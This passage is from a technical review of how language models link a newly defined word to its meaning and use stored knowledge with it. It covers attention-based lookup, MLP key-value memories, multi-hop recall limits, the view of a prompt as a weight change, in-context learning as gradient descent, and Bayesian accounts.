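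Concept induction heads are the best evidence that a model has the components to link a new word to its definition and look it up later, because they copy meanings from the ends of words. The experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* is also consistent with this, since a single vector at the end of a description was enough for a model to use the description, if the vector was there early. But nobody has shown a concept induction head copying a newly defined meaning from the end of a definition.

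On route (b), "plested" picks up only a pointer, something like "the first word this text defined". At the colon, the model copies that pointer and follows it back to the definition. Lookbacks and the order-of-mention vectors that Zhou found both work this way. The evidence for this route is stronger than for the other two, because patching a pointer produced answers such as "beer" that are hard to explain otherwise. However, that patching was done at the colon, not at a later mention of a name, so it is better evidence about the answer position than about a word like "plested".

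If the model's representation of "plested" held only a pointer to its definition, then in a prompt with one definition the pointer would be the same whether the word meant fear or support. A probe on that representation could not detect the meaning, even if the model answered every question correctly.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts that end by mentioning an object again. In one example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Probes could read both colours from the state at the last "cup", although nobody had asked about either. This favours route (a), since the model had brought the values forward. But the probes' success depended on how close the earlier sentences were, and Steele and colleagues conclude that the model reads the colour again from its source when a question requires it. Probes could therefore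 decode a meaning at "plested" even if the model takes its answer from the definition instead.

On route (c), heads at the colon attend directly to words like "scared" and "avoid", without relying on anything at "plested". The best evidence comes from *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from its prompt, such as "Einstein", and controlled which of its 36 layers could attend to the name. Layers in the first half retrieved nothing by themselves. Two groups in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end, did almost all of the retrieval. When the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the name but let it attend to everything else, the model almost always failed, so the words around the name evidently didn't store a copy of it.

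Those words did help in another way. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name, the model often produced a different version of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, it often gave a wrong name or none, and its late layers attended much less to the right name. Restoring the lost attention at the answer position fixed most of these errors. The other words had been guiding attention, which is close to what a pointer does on route (b). Using a pointer to find the source is therefore compatible with reading directly from it, and a model may well do both.

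The finding that other words don't store the name had one exception. When a short description such as "a physicist" followed "Einstein", the model could sometimes recover the name from the description alone. This didn't work with a wrong description or with "a human", so it seems to depend on an association the model already had. An invented word has no prior association with its definition, so this result is only weak evidence that the model forms a summary at the end of the definition.

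A name is also much easier to read in a late layer than a definition. The model only has to repeat "Einstein", but it has to combine "scared", "avoid" and their grammar, then apply the result to councilmen and demonstrators. If it first read the separate words around layer 20, it would have few layers left to do this. Direct reading is more plausible if earlier layers have already combined the words of the definition at those words' own positions.

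The task probably matters as well. The word after a name like "Bob" rarely depends on which country Bob lives in, so a model can leave looking up the country until a question requires it, with little effect on its predictions. The word after "plested" depends heavily on what the verb means, so the model needs the meaning immediately. WinoDict has no separate question, so the later use of the word is also the answer position, and the model would have to follow a pointer there within the remaining layers. Experiments on names and attributes may therefore underestimate how often a model retrieves a meaning as soon as it reaches the word. Testing this would require patching and probing at "plested" itself while changing only the definition.

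## How stored knowledge fills in what the definition leaves out

Once a model has linked "plested" to fear, it still needs general knowledge from its weights to tell that the councilmen are the ones more likely to fear violence. The two steps are easier to separate in a simpler case. From "A wug is a robin", a reader will infer that a wug can fly. The prompt links "wug" to "robin", but the knowledge that robins fly has to come from the model's weights.

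### MLPs as key-value memories

MLPs contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored knowledge. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the view of MLPs as a memory that Kaplan and colleagues draw on to explain how models assemble words. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP's output for an incoming vector $x$ is

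$$
\text{MLP}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i
$$

Here $f$ is the nonlinear function, the keys $k_i$ are the rows of the first weight matrix, and the values $v_i$ are the rows of the second. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the MLP adds to the residual stream. Attention heads also use keys and values, but they compute them from each prompt, whereas an MLP's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every prompt.

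Any MLP of this form can be written as such a sum, so the formula doesn't show that the keys and values mean anything. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of the MLP. Geva and colleagues looked for meaning in the keys by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model and collecting the 25 training passages that matched each one best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages that end in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 they had more to do with meaning, such as passages about television shows.

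An MLP retrieves a blend of the values whose keys partly match its input, rather than a single entry. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value.

### Recalling a fact about a known thing

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They propose three steps:

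1. At the last token of the subject ("Music"), the early MLPs add many things the model associates with the subject. The researchers call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at that last token use the relation to extract the one relevant attribute from the enriched subject.

To measure enrichment, the researchers converted the subject's hidden state into scores for vocabulary words and calculated what share of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to almost half. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off the attention parts cut it by less than 30%.

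Blocking attention from the last token showed the order of the other two steps. Blocking its attention to the relation words lowered the answer's probability most in earlier layers, by 35–45%, while blocking its attention to the subject had the most effect in later layers, lowering it by up to 60%. In 68% of prompts, the model's answer ranked first among all words in the output of at least one attention layer. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the attention heads select an attribute rather than just passing on the most prominent one.

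The study covers two old models and only the prompts they answered correctly. It also found that some attention heads store subject-attribute pairs in their weights, so MLPs are not the only place facts are stored. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that facts in Qwen models are concentrated more in attention.

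### Whether a new word can be enriched

At the first mention of "wug", no layer can add that it flies, because "robin" comes later in the text. At the later use, a model could add this fact in two ways.

Attention heads could copy the bare meaning "robin" to "wug", and MLPs in higher layers could then add associations, as they would for a known bird. This works only if those MLPs store the relevant knowledge, but in GPT-2 and GPT-J such associations came mainly from MLPs in early layers.

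Alternatively, the enrichment could happen before the copying. The "robin" in the definition is an ordinary word, so the early MLPs enrich it at its own position. A head at the later "wug" could then copy from a state that already includes flying, and no MLP would need to recall anything at "wug". But one head can copy only a small part of a state. In GPT-3, each head passes on 128 numbers from a vector of 12,288, so unless several heads copied different parts, "wug" would get only some of the robin's properties.

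"Plest" is harder because its definition is a phrase. The early MLPs can enrich "scared" and "avoid" separately, but the combined meaning forms only in later layers, and only MLPs above those can enrich it. If this is right, models should build more easily on a one-word definition than on a phrase. PaLM's WinoDict scores showed no such advantage when the synonym or definition came before the sentence, but there were too few items to rule one out.

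Nobody seems to have traced either process in a model as it reads a newly defined word. The evidence comes from tests of behaviour and from experiments on known people and places.

### COMPS and the wug that is a robin

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested directly whether new words inherit properties. Their items cover 152 animals and 944 properties, and use four invented words. A model is right if it gives the property a higher probability in the true sentence than in the false one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the averages for 22 models, all small by today's standards:

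| Test | True sentence | False sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known animal | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| New word | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 47.2% |

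In the second test, the models did as well with "wug" as with the animals' own names. But a model can pass that test without connecting "wug" to anything. The two versions differ only in whether they contain "robin" or "penguin", and seeing "robin" a few words earlier might make "fly" more likely whatever the sentence is about.

The distractor removes this shortcut, since both animals now appear in both versions and only the choice of "wug" or "dax" differs. Accuracy fell, reaching chance when the distractor came just before the conclusion. Larger left-to-right models did worse here. GPT-J scored up to 26 points below chance, even on items where it could match the property to the right animal, which means it usually assigned the property to the word defined last. On a smaller set of items, every version of GPT-3 also scored below chance.

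Misra and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial cues instead of reasoning about properties. As further evidence, they note that in the second test the models were right on 41% of the items where they had mixed up the known animals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because guessing would give 50%. The 41% and the overall score together imply that the models were right on roughly 80% of the items where they had not mixed up the animals, so their answers about wugs did depend on their stored knowledge of robins.

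The distractor result also has two possible explanations, which the test doesn't distinguish. The model may be unable to carry a robin's properties over to a new word, or it may mix up which word goes with which animal. The bias towards the most recent sentence suggests a mix-up. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar drop to random guessing when irrelevant premises were added to simple syllogisms. Those syllogisms require no stored knowledge, because the prompt supplies every fact.

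### What instructions and examples change

A bare prompt may not make the task clear. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) reused the distractor items to test 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, adding instructions and up to six solved examples to the prompt. The animals, properties and invented words in the examples differed from those in the test, so a model couldn't copy an answer.

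Without examples, the models scored about at chance on average. With instructions and more examples, they improved steadily until they did about as well with the new words as with the animals. They must therefore have already been able to distinguish the wug from the dax, and their low scores on the original test partly reflect the test's format.

The researchers then reworded the task as the question "Which one of them has a flat tail?", to be answered with "wug" or "dax". In each set of examples, the right answer was always the first-mentioned word or always the second. Many models, including Llama-2-7B, learned that position instead of the meaning and did badly when the test reversed it. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the four models with extra training to follow instructions stayed well above chance, although one of those four, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to answer with the first-mentioned word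 even when the right answer in every example was the second.

Apart from position, the question may also be harder because it probably takes more steps. In the original form, the model starts from "wug" and finds a property, while in the question it starts from a property and has to check it against two animals before it can name a word.

### Category or resemblance

A model might infer that a wug flies because wugs belong to a category whose members fly, or because its internal representation of a wug resembles those of things that fly. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate these explanations by asking four models about known categories and an invented property, with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

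The models followed category membership 79% to 90% of the time. They were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on people's judgements of the odd one out among three objects.

The researchers then searched the hidden states for a component that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They swapped this component between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as it should. At the best position and layer, the answer did so 80% to 90% of the time. Swaps worked best at the last token of the second category ("robins"), around layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Swaps at "birds" had little effect, as the causal mask would suggest, because "robins" comes later in the prompt and can't affect the hidden state at "birds".

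The swaps worked only 63% to 67% of the time on hard cases, meaning members that don't much resemble their category and non-members that do (such as a bee, which the measure rates as close to a bird). With a similarity measure based on how words are used, the drop was much smaller, to 81–85%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' representations. But part of the drop may simply be because the models tend to get the hard cases wrong anyway, in which case a swap will fail to produce the right answer however the component represents them.

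The two explanations are hard to tell apart for a word like "wug", because the model knows what a wug resembles only from the definition. Testing them would take a definition for which they make different predictions, such as "A wug is a bird that looks and lives like a mole".

### Running out of layers

Even a model with all the relevant knowledge can fail to use it because information moves only upwards through the layers. Suppose the meaning of a new word is complete after layer $\ell_{\text{meaning}}$, an attention head copies it to the later use in layer $\ell_{\text{copy}}$, and the MLP in layer $\ell_{\text{fact}}$ is the highest one that can supply the needed fact. In a model with $L$ layers, enrichment at the later use then requires

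$$
\ell_{\text{meaning}}<\ell_{\text{copy}}\le\ell_{\text{fact}}\le L
$$

Attention can copy the meaning in the same layer where the MLP recalls the fact, because attention normally comes before the MLP in each layer. If the meaning arrives after the last layer that stores the fact, the model can't go back to that layer to recall it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this constraint with two-step questions about stored facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, then recall Yoko Ono. The researchers inserted hidden states into another prompt that led the model to describe them, and noted the first layer at which each name came out. These are the averages for questions that two Llama 3 models answered correctly:

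| Stage | 8B model (32 layers) | 70B model (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Information crosses to the last token | 10.2 | 29.1 |
| "Yoko Ono" is readable at the last token | 13.5 | 30.7 |

The order fits a two-step process. However, the intermediate name was readable at "Imagine" in only 46% of these questions for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, so either the method misses many cases or the models sometimes use a different process.

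Biran and colleagues then studied questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" gives the model another pass through layers it has already used. It corrected 32% to 66% of the errors across six models. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 combinations. The researchers also suggest that models fail when they are too late in identifying the name that the first fact supplies. In Llama 3 8B, that name appeared three layers later on average in wrong answers than in correct ones. The difference was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the name appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers.

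Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work strictly step by step. They found the usual order for two-step questions. With four-step questions, however, the final answer was readable at the last token of Llama 3 8B's prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name was readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that the early layers recall many loosely associated things at once, including likely answers, and that later attention selects among them. A model could do the same with "plest", since "councilmen", "refused", "permit" and "violence" may together suggest fear before any attention head has retrieved the definition. A right answer would then depend little on the new word.

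### Why the meaning has to arrive in a familiar form

Even if the copied meaning arrives early, it must also match the keys of the MLPs that should respond to it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides evidence for this from facts that models learned through further training. After training on a person's new citizenship, models could state the new country 97% to 100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of questions that required a further step, such as naming that country's head of state, correctly. For facts they already knew, they answered 51% to 54% of such questions correctly.

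The second step still worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the end of "the country of citizenship of [person]" hardly resembled the state the model forms when it reads the new country's name. Replacing the first state with the second raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. The extra training had taught the model to output the country's name without giving it a representation that later layers could use.

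*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar requirement for a simplified transformer, which can take the second step only if the result of the first resembles the model's representation of the same entity when it is given as input. For a new word, this suggests that the state at the later "wug" must closely resemble the model's ordinary state for "robin". A reference to the definition, or a state that only lets the model produce the word "robin", would not trigger the same recall.

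Small models can also know a fact but fail to use it as the second step of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts, only some of which also appeared in two-step examples. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from that group; otherwise it stayed near chance. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look facts up. Sharing weights between the lower and upper four layers, so that the same four layers run twice, solved the problem. If large models have the same weakness, facts that training rarely used as a second step would be the hardest to connect to a new word.

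### One fact from the prompt and one from memory

To use a newly defined word, a model must combine the definition in the prompt with further knowledge in its weights. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested each source separately. They asked three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) questions that combine several facts, and had them answer without written reasoning. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 sets of irrelevant facts, all three models combined two facts correctly 100% of the time. When the models had to recall both facts from memory, they succeeded only 37% to 64% of the time, although they knew each fact separately.

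Even the first task can be too hard for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers gave the models three people's birth years, told them who else was born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. None of the models reliably did better than guessing.

Neither study tests whether a model can combine a fact from the prompt with one stored in its weights. The closest evidence is in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), where Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through further training. They failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed with one invented and one real fact. However, the invented fact was in the weights rather than the prompt, which probably made it harder to use. Large models now follow links within a prompt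 almost perfectly, so with a new word they are more likely to fail at recalling the stored fact in the layers that remain.

Recall of this kind varies a lot between models. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

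### How written reasoning relaxes the constraint

All these limits apply to a single pass through the layers. When a model writes out its reasoning, it makes a new pass for every token, and each new token becomes part of its input. If it writes "To plest something is to fear it" before answering, the familiar word "fear" enters at the first layer, and every layer, including the early MLPs, can process it. The model no longer has to find the meaning and use it in the same pass. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching for answering such questions.

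Most current models can reason this way, so a user will seldom notice the depth constraint with a word as simple as "plest". The constraint still matters to anyone examining the hidden states, because written reasoning comes after the sentence it is about, and the causal mask stops it from changing any state at "plested". A model may therefore explain correctly who plested violence and why, even if its state at that word never contained anything about fear.

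## Whether the prompt acts as a temporary change of weights

A model that has read a definition of "plest" handles "plested" as if it had learned the word, although its weights have not changed. Some researchers explain this by treating the prompt as equivalent to a change of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this idea. For any prompt and any token, some change to the MLP's weights would produce the same output with the prompt removed. The proof takes only two lines, but the result is easy to overinterpret.

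### A patch that replaces the definition

Take a single layer at the token "plested". Let $a$ be the vector that the attention part passes to the MLP when the definition is missing from the prompt, and $a+d$ the vector it passes when the definition is there. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix $W$. (Vectors are columns here, so the matrix goes on the left.) Dherin and colleagues add the following "patch" to that matrix:

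$$
\Delta W=\frac{(W d)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}
$$

Applying the patched matrix to $a$, the vector without the definition, gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
(W+\Delta W)\,a &= Wa+Wd\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{|a|^2}\\
&= Wa+Wd=W(a+d)
\end{aligned}
$$

This is what the original matrix produces with the definition in the prompt. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so the MLP's output is the same. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero. Many other patches would also work, but this one is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and it has no effect on vectors perpendicular to $a$.

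For a two-dimensional example, suppose the first number in the vector is 1 for a verb, and the second is positive for fear and negative for support. Without a definition, the vector at "plested" is $a=(1,0)$. Defining the word as fear adds $d=(0,2)$. Then, with an arbitrary $W$,

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Wd=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}
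$$

The patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(5,5)$, the same output the original matrix gives for $(1,2)$. The patched MLP responds to any verb as the original would to a verb about fear. If the prompt had defined "plest" as support, $d$ would be $(0,-2)$ and every entry of the patch would have the opposite sign.

The example also shows why each token needs its own patch. "Refused" is a verb too, so suppose its vector is also $(1,0)$. The original matrix maps it to $(1,3)$, and a definition of "plest" shouldn't change that. But the patch for "plested" would change the result to $(5,5)$, and the model would treat refusing as a kind of fearing.

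In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries $d$ past the MLP to the layer's output. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add $d$ to the constant term at the end of the MLP. They tested the full method on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the outputs with the prompt and with the patches differed by about a millionth.

### Extensions and tests on Gemma 3

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position, to layers above the first and to a more realistic form of normalisation. They too tested it only on regression.

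*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers the designs of current models, including Gemma, Llama, Falcon and mixture-of-experts models. Many of these have no constant term to absorb $d$, so in Gemma the researchers adjust a vector of weights that rescales the MLP's output. To patch a whole model, they first run it with the prompt and record each layer's output. They then run it without the prompt and, starting from the first layer, compute the patch that makes each layer's output match the record.

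The researchers tested this on the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. At every step, they computed new patches to replace the prompt and all the text generated so far, then compared the patched model's next-token prediction with the original's. With 32-bit numbers, the top predictions always matched. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that models often use, they matched for 87.5% of tokens, and a more numerically stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon-7B and, with an image in the prompt, on a larger Gemma 3.

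In these tests, the researchers built the patches from a run that had the prompt, so only rounding errors could make the outputs differ. A perfect match confirms that the equations describe Gemma's architecture correctly, but it adds nothing to what we know about how Gemma understands a prompt.

### What the patch leaves unexplained

The patch contains $d$, the difference that the definition makes to attention's output. The formula for the patch at "plested" therefore takes as given that attention has already found the definition and brought back either its meaning or a pointer to it. At the first mention of "plest", the definition hasn't appeared yet, so both $d$ and the patch are zero.

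The model never computes the patch either. Finding $d$ takes two runs, one with the definition and one without, and Dherin and colleagues describe it as an analytical device, comparable to a counterfactual experiment. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that a transformer does not necessarily learn this way just because a prompt can be rewritten as a weight change.

The theorem also holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. An untrained network can't use a definition, but an exact patch still exists for every prompt, so the existence of a patch doesn't show that a model can learn from a definition. The same proof works if another kind of network replaces attention. In Dherin and colleagues' regression tests, though, each further example changed the patch less and less in a network with attention, while the patches never settled in a recurrent network,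 an older design. This difference is some evidence of how well each design takes in a series of examples, but weaker evidence of how it handles a prompt with one definition.

The patch also doesn't show where in the model the meaning is. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of patches give the same output. In theory, patches in the last layer alone would be enough, although in practice rounding errors make this unreliable. A patch in layer 20 therefore isn't evidence that layer 20 holds the meaning of "plest". The theory is also consistent with every route by which a definition might reach the answer. If the model retrieves the meaning at "plested", the patch there depends on the meaning. If the model uses the definition only when it has to answer a question, the patch at the answer position depends on the meaning instead.

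The keys and values that each attention head computes for every token in the definition are a better candidate for temporary weights. The software running the model normally keeps them in memory until the text is finished. Unlike the patch, they are actually computed by the model, and they stay the same whichever token comes next. They also do much the same job as the fixed keys and values in an MLP's weights, so a definition adds temporary entries to a memory that works somewhat like the permanent one in the MLP.

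For a simplified attention head without the softmax function, the comparison with weights is exact. Dherin and colleagues show that the definition's contribution at a token with query $q$ is then

$$
d=\Big(\sum_{j\in\text{definition}} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\,q
$$

The matrix in brackets depends only on the definition, so the model could compute it once and apply it to every later token. In ordinary attention, softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on how well all the others match, so no single matrix can reproduce the result exactly.

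### Making the patch permanent

If the patches for different tokens are similar enough, their average might permanently replace the definition. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They ran the model on a set of example questions with and without an instruction, then solved for the single permanent change to each layer's weights that best reproduced the instruction's effect on all the examples.

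This worked well for simple instructions. Ten examples were enough for the patched model to add or multiply three numbers with 100% accuracy without being told which to do. But when the task was to name a country's capital or the country a capital belongs to, it got only 47.6% right, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

The test closest to learning a new word used small invented dictionaries that paired keys with values. With the dictionary in the prompt, the model always gave the right value. These are the patched model's scores without it (in %):

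| Entries in the dictionary | Questions worded as in the examples | Questions worded differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

The perfect score with one entry is weak evidence, because a patch that made the model give the same answer to every question would also get 100%. The larger dictionaries are better evidence. Guessing among the 32 values would be right about 3% of the time, so 42.7% means the patch stored many of the pairs. But it stored them in a form tied to the wording of the questions. Changing "The value of this key is" to "What is stored under this key?" is a small change, much smaller than going from a definition of "plest" to a sentence about councilmen. A definition in the prompt works better with new wording because attention computes a new $d$ for every token.

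### Gradient descent inside the model

Some researchers go further and propose that the model trains itself while it processes the prompt. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simplified attention layer can reproduce such a step.

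Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and a linear model $y=Mx$ has to fit them. If $M$ starts at zero and the step size is $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$
M=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so for a new input } x:\quad Mx=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)
$$

The second formula describes an attention head without softmax, in which the new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys and their answers are the values. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained such a layer on random regression problems and found that training led it to this solution, with predictions practically identical to those of one gradient step. Models with several layers used a refined version of gradient descent and did better than the plain version. The researchers expect their findings to explain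 only a limited part of in-context learning.

Their networks were built and trained for regression, and differ greatly from language models. Dai, Sun and colleagues studied GPT-type models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), and reported that examples in a prompt change the models' attention outputs in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples does. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a corrected measure, on which 1 means that both changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Across five datasets, the trained model scored 0.04 to 0.17, while an untrained network, which can't learn from a prompt at all, scored 0.04 to 0.18. The trained model did better than the untrained one on three of the five datasets by a second measure, based on changes in where the heads attend,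 so the evidence isn't entirely negative, but most of the reported similarity evidently has nothing to do with learning.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that in gradient descent, the change to a layer depends on the error at the output, and therefore on all the layers above it. When a model reads a prompt, however, a layer receives information only from the layers below it.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, add that von Oswald and colleagues' solution would require over 99.99% of the entries in a model's query and key matrices to be zero. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, far fewer are close to zero. Another objection is that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers a lot. This doesn't rule out versions of gradient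 descent that take one example at a time, because their results do depend on order.

The dispute hardly matters for a single definition. With $N=1$, the formula reduces to $Mx=\eta\,y_1(x_1\cdot x)$. If $x_1$ stands for "plest" and $y_1$ for its meaning, the model retrieves the meaning in proportion to how well the current word $x$ matches "plest", which is an ordinary lookup by an attention head. Gradient descent goes beyond a lookup by finding one rule that fits many examples, but here there is only one example. The formula also assumes that the meaning is already a single vector paired with the word, so the model must first have read the definition and linked it to "plest".

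Dherin and colleagues also connect their patches with gradient descent. The patch changes a little with each further token of the prompt, and each change can be written as a gradient step. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* criticizes Dai and colleagues on similar grounds, because they never identify the function that their gradient steps are supposed to reduce.

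### Inference over concepts learned in training

The forum post also argues that a typical prompt for a language model poses a different problem from regression. A model that continues "What is the capital of Germany?" has already learned that the answer is Berlin. Examples in the prompt help mainly by making clear that the text is a series of questions with correct answers, rather than a list of questions or a joke.

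Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues built a general theory on this idea, which a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains. They assume that every training document reflects some hidden "concept", such as news articles with their topics, and that a model learns to infer the concept because doing so helps it predict the next word. Given a prompt, the model then weighs all the concepts it has learned:

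$$
p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})
$$

The last factor is the probability of concept $c$ after reading the prompt, so this is Bayesian inference. On this view, the prompt only helps the model identify a concept it already learned in training. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with this structure, the networks became able to learn from prompts.

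The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Min and colleagues, which the post also describes. They gave 12 models examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks, but replaced the correct answers with random ones. Accuracy barely fell and stayed well above what the models achieved without examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones, or the answers with random English words, lowered accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. The examples apparently helped the models identify a familiar task rather than teaching them the relation between question and answer.

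A definition can't work in quite that way, because replacing the meaning of "plest" with a random one should change the model's answer, as WinoDict assumes. The Stanford post mentions a similar difficulty. GPT-3 could learn an arbitrary scheme that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports, and the pairing in those examples did matter. The post suggests that a concept might combine several hidden variables, so that a model can infer a new combination of familiar parts.

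On that reading, the theory fits "plest" fairly well. The concept of fear and the relation "this word means that" are both familiar from training, and only their combination is new. A definition also gives much more direct evidence than an example does. The post makes the same point about task descriptions, which it treats as explicit observations of the concept.

The theory is most useful for explaining conflicts between a definition and what the model already expects. In Bayesian terms, the odds after reading a definition are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. As a made-up example, suppose a definition favours a new meaning over another by 100 to 1. If the word is invented and the odds start even, the new meaning ends up ahead by 100 to 1. If the word is familiar and its usual meaning starts ahead by 10,000 to 1, the usual meaning is still ahead by 100 to 1 after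 the definition. This would explain why PaLM did worse on familiar words with new definitions than on invented ones. It also fits Goworek and Dubossarsky's finding that a single later sentence can undo a redefinition, since that sentence is more evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this kind of Bayesian model to large language models, and uses the same framework for changes to the prompt and changes to a model's internal vectors.

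However, the theory can accommodate nearly every result if its concepts can include any pairing of a string with a meaning. It also describes what a model computes but not how, so it doesn't predict which layer or token position will hold the meaning of "plest". It is compatible with lookup by attention heads, which would be one way to carry out the inference.

### Giving the new word a vector of its own

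Researchers can also add a word to a model through a very small but real change to its weights. Each token's initial vector, its embedding, comes from a table that is part of the weights. Researchers can add a row to this table for the new word and leave everything else unchanged.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a new word to a model and trained only the word's embedding, using example answers that shared some quality, such as being flattering, being wrong or having a certain length. Using the word in a request then made the model's answers show that quality. The model could also often explain the word. When asked about one that stood for incorrect answers, it described a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such explanations, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word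 and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

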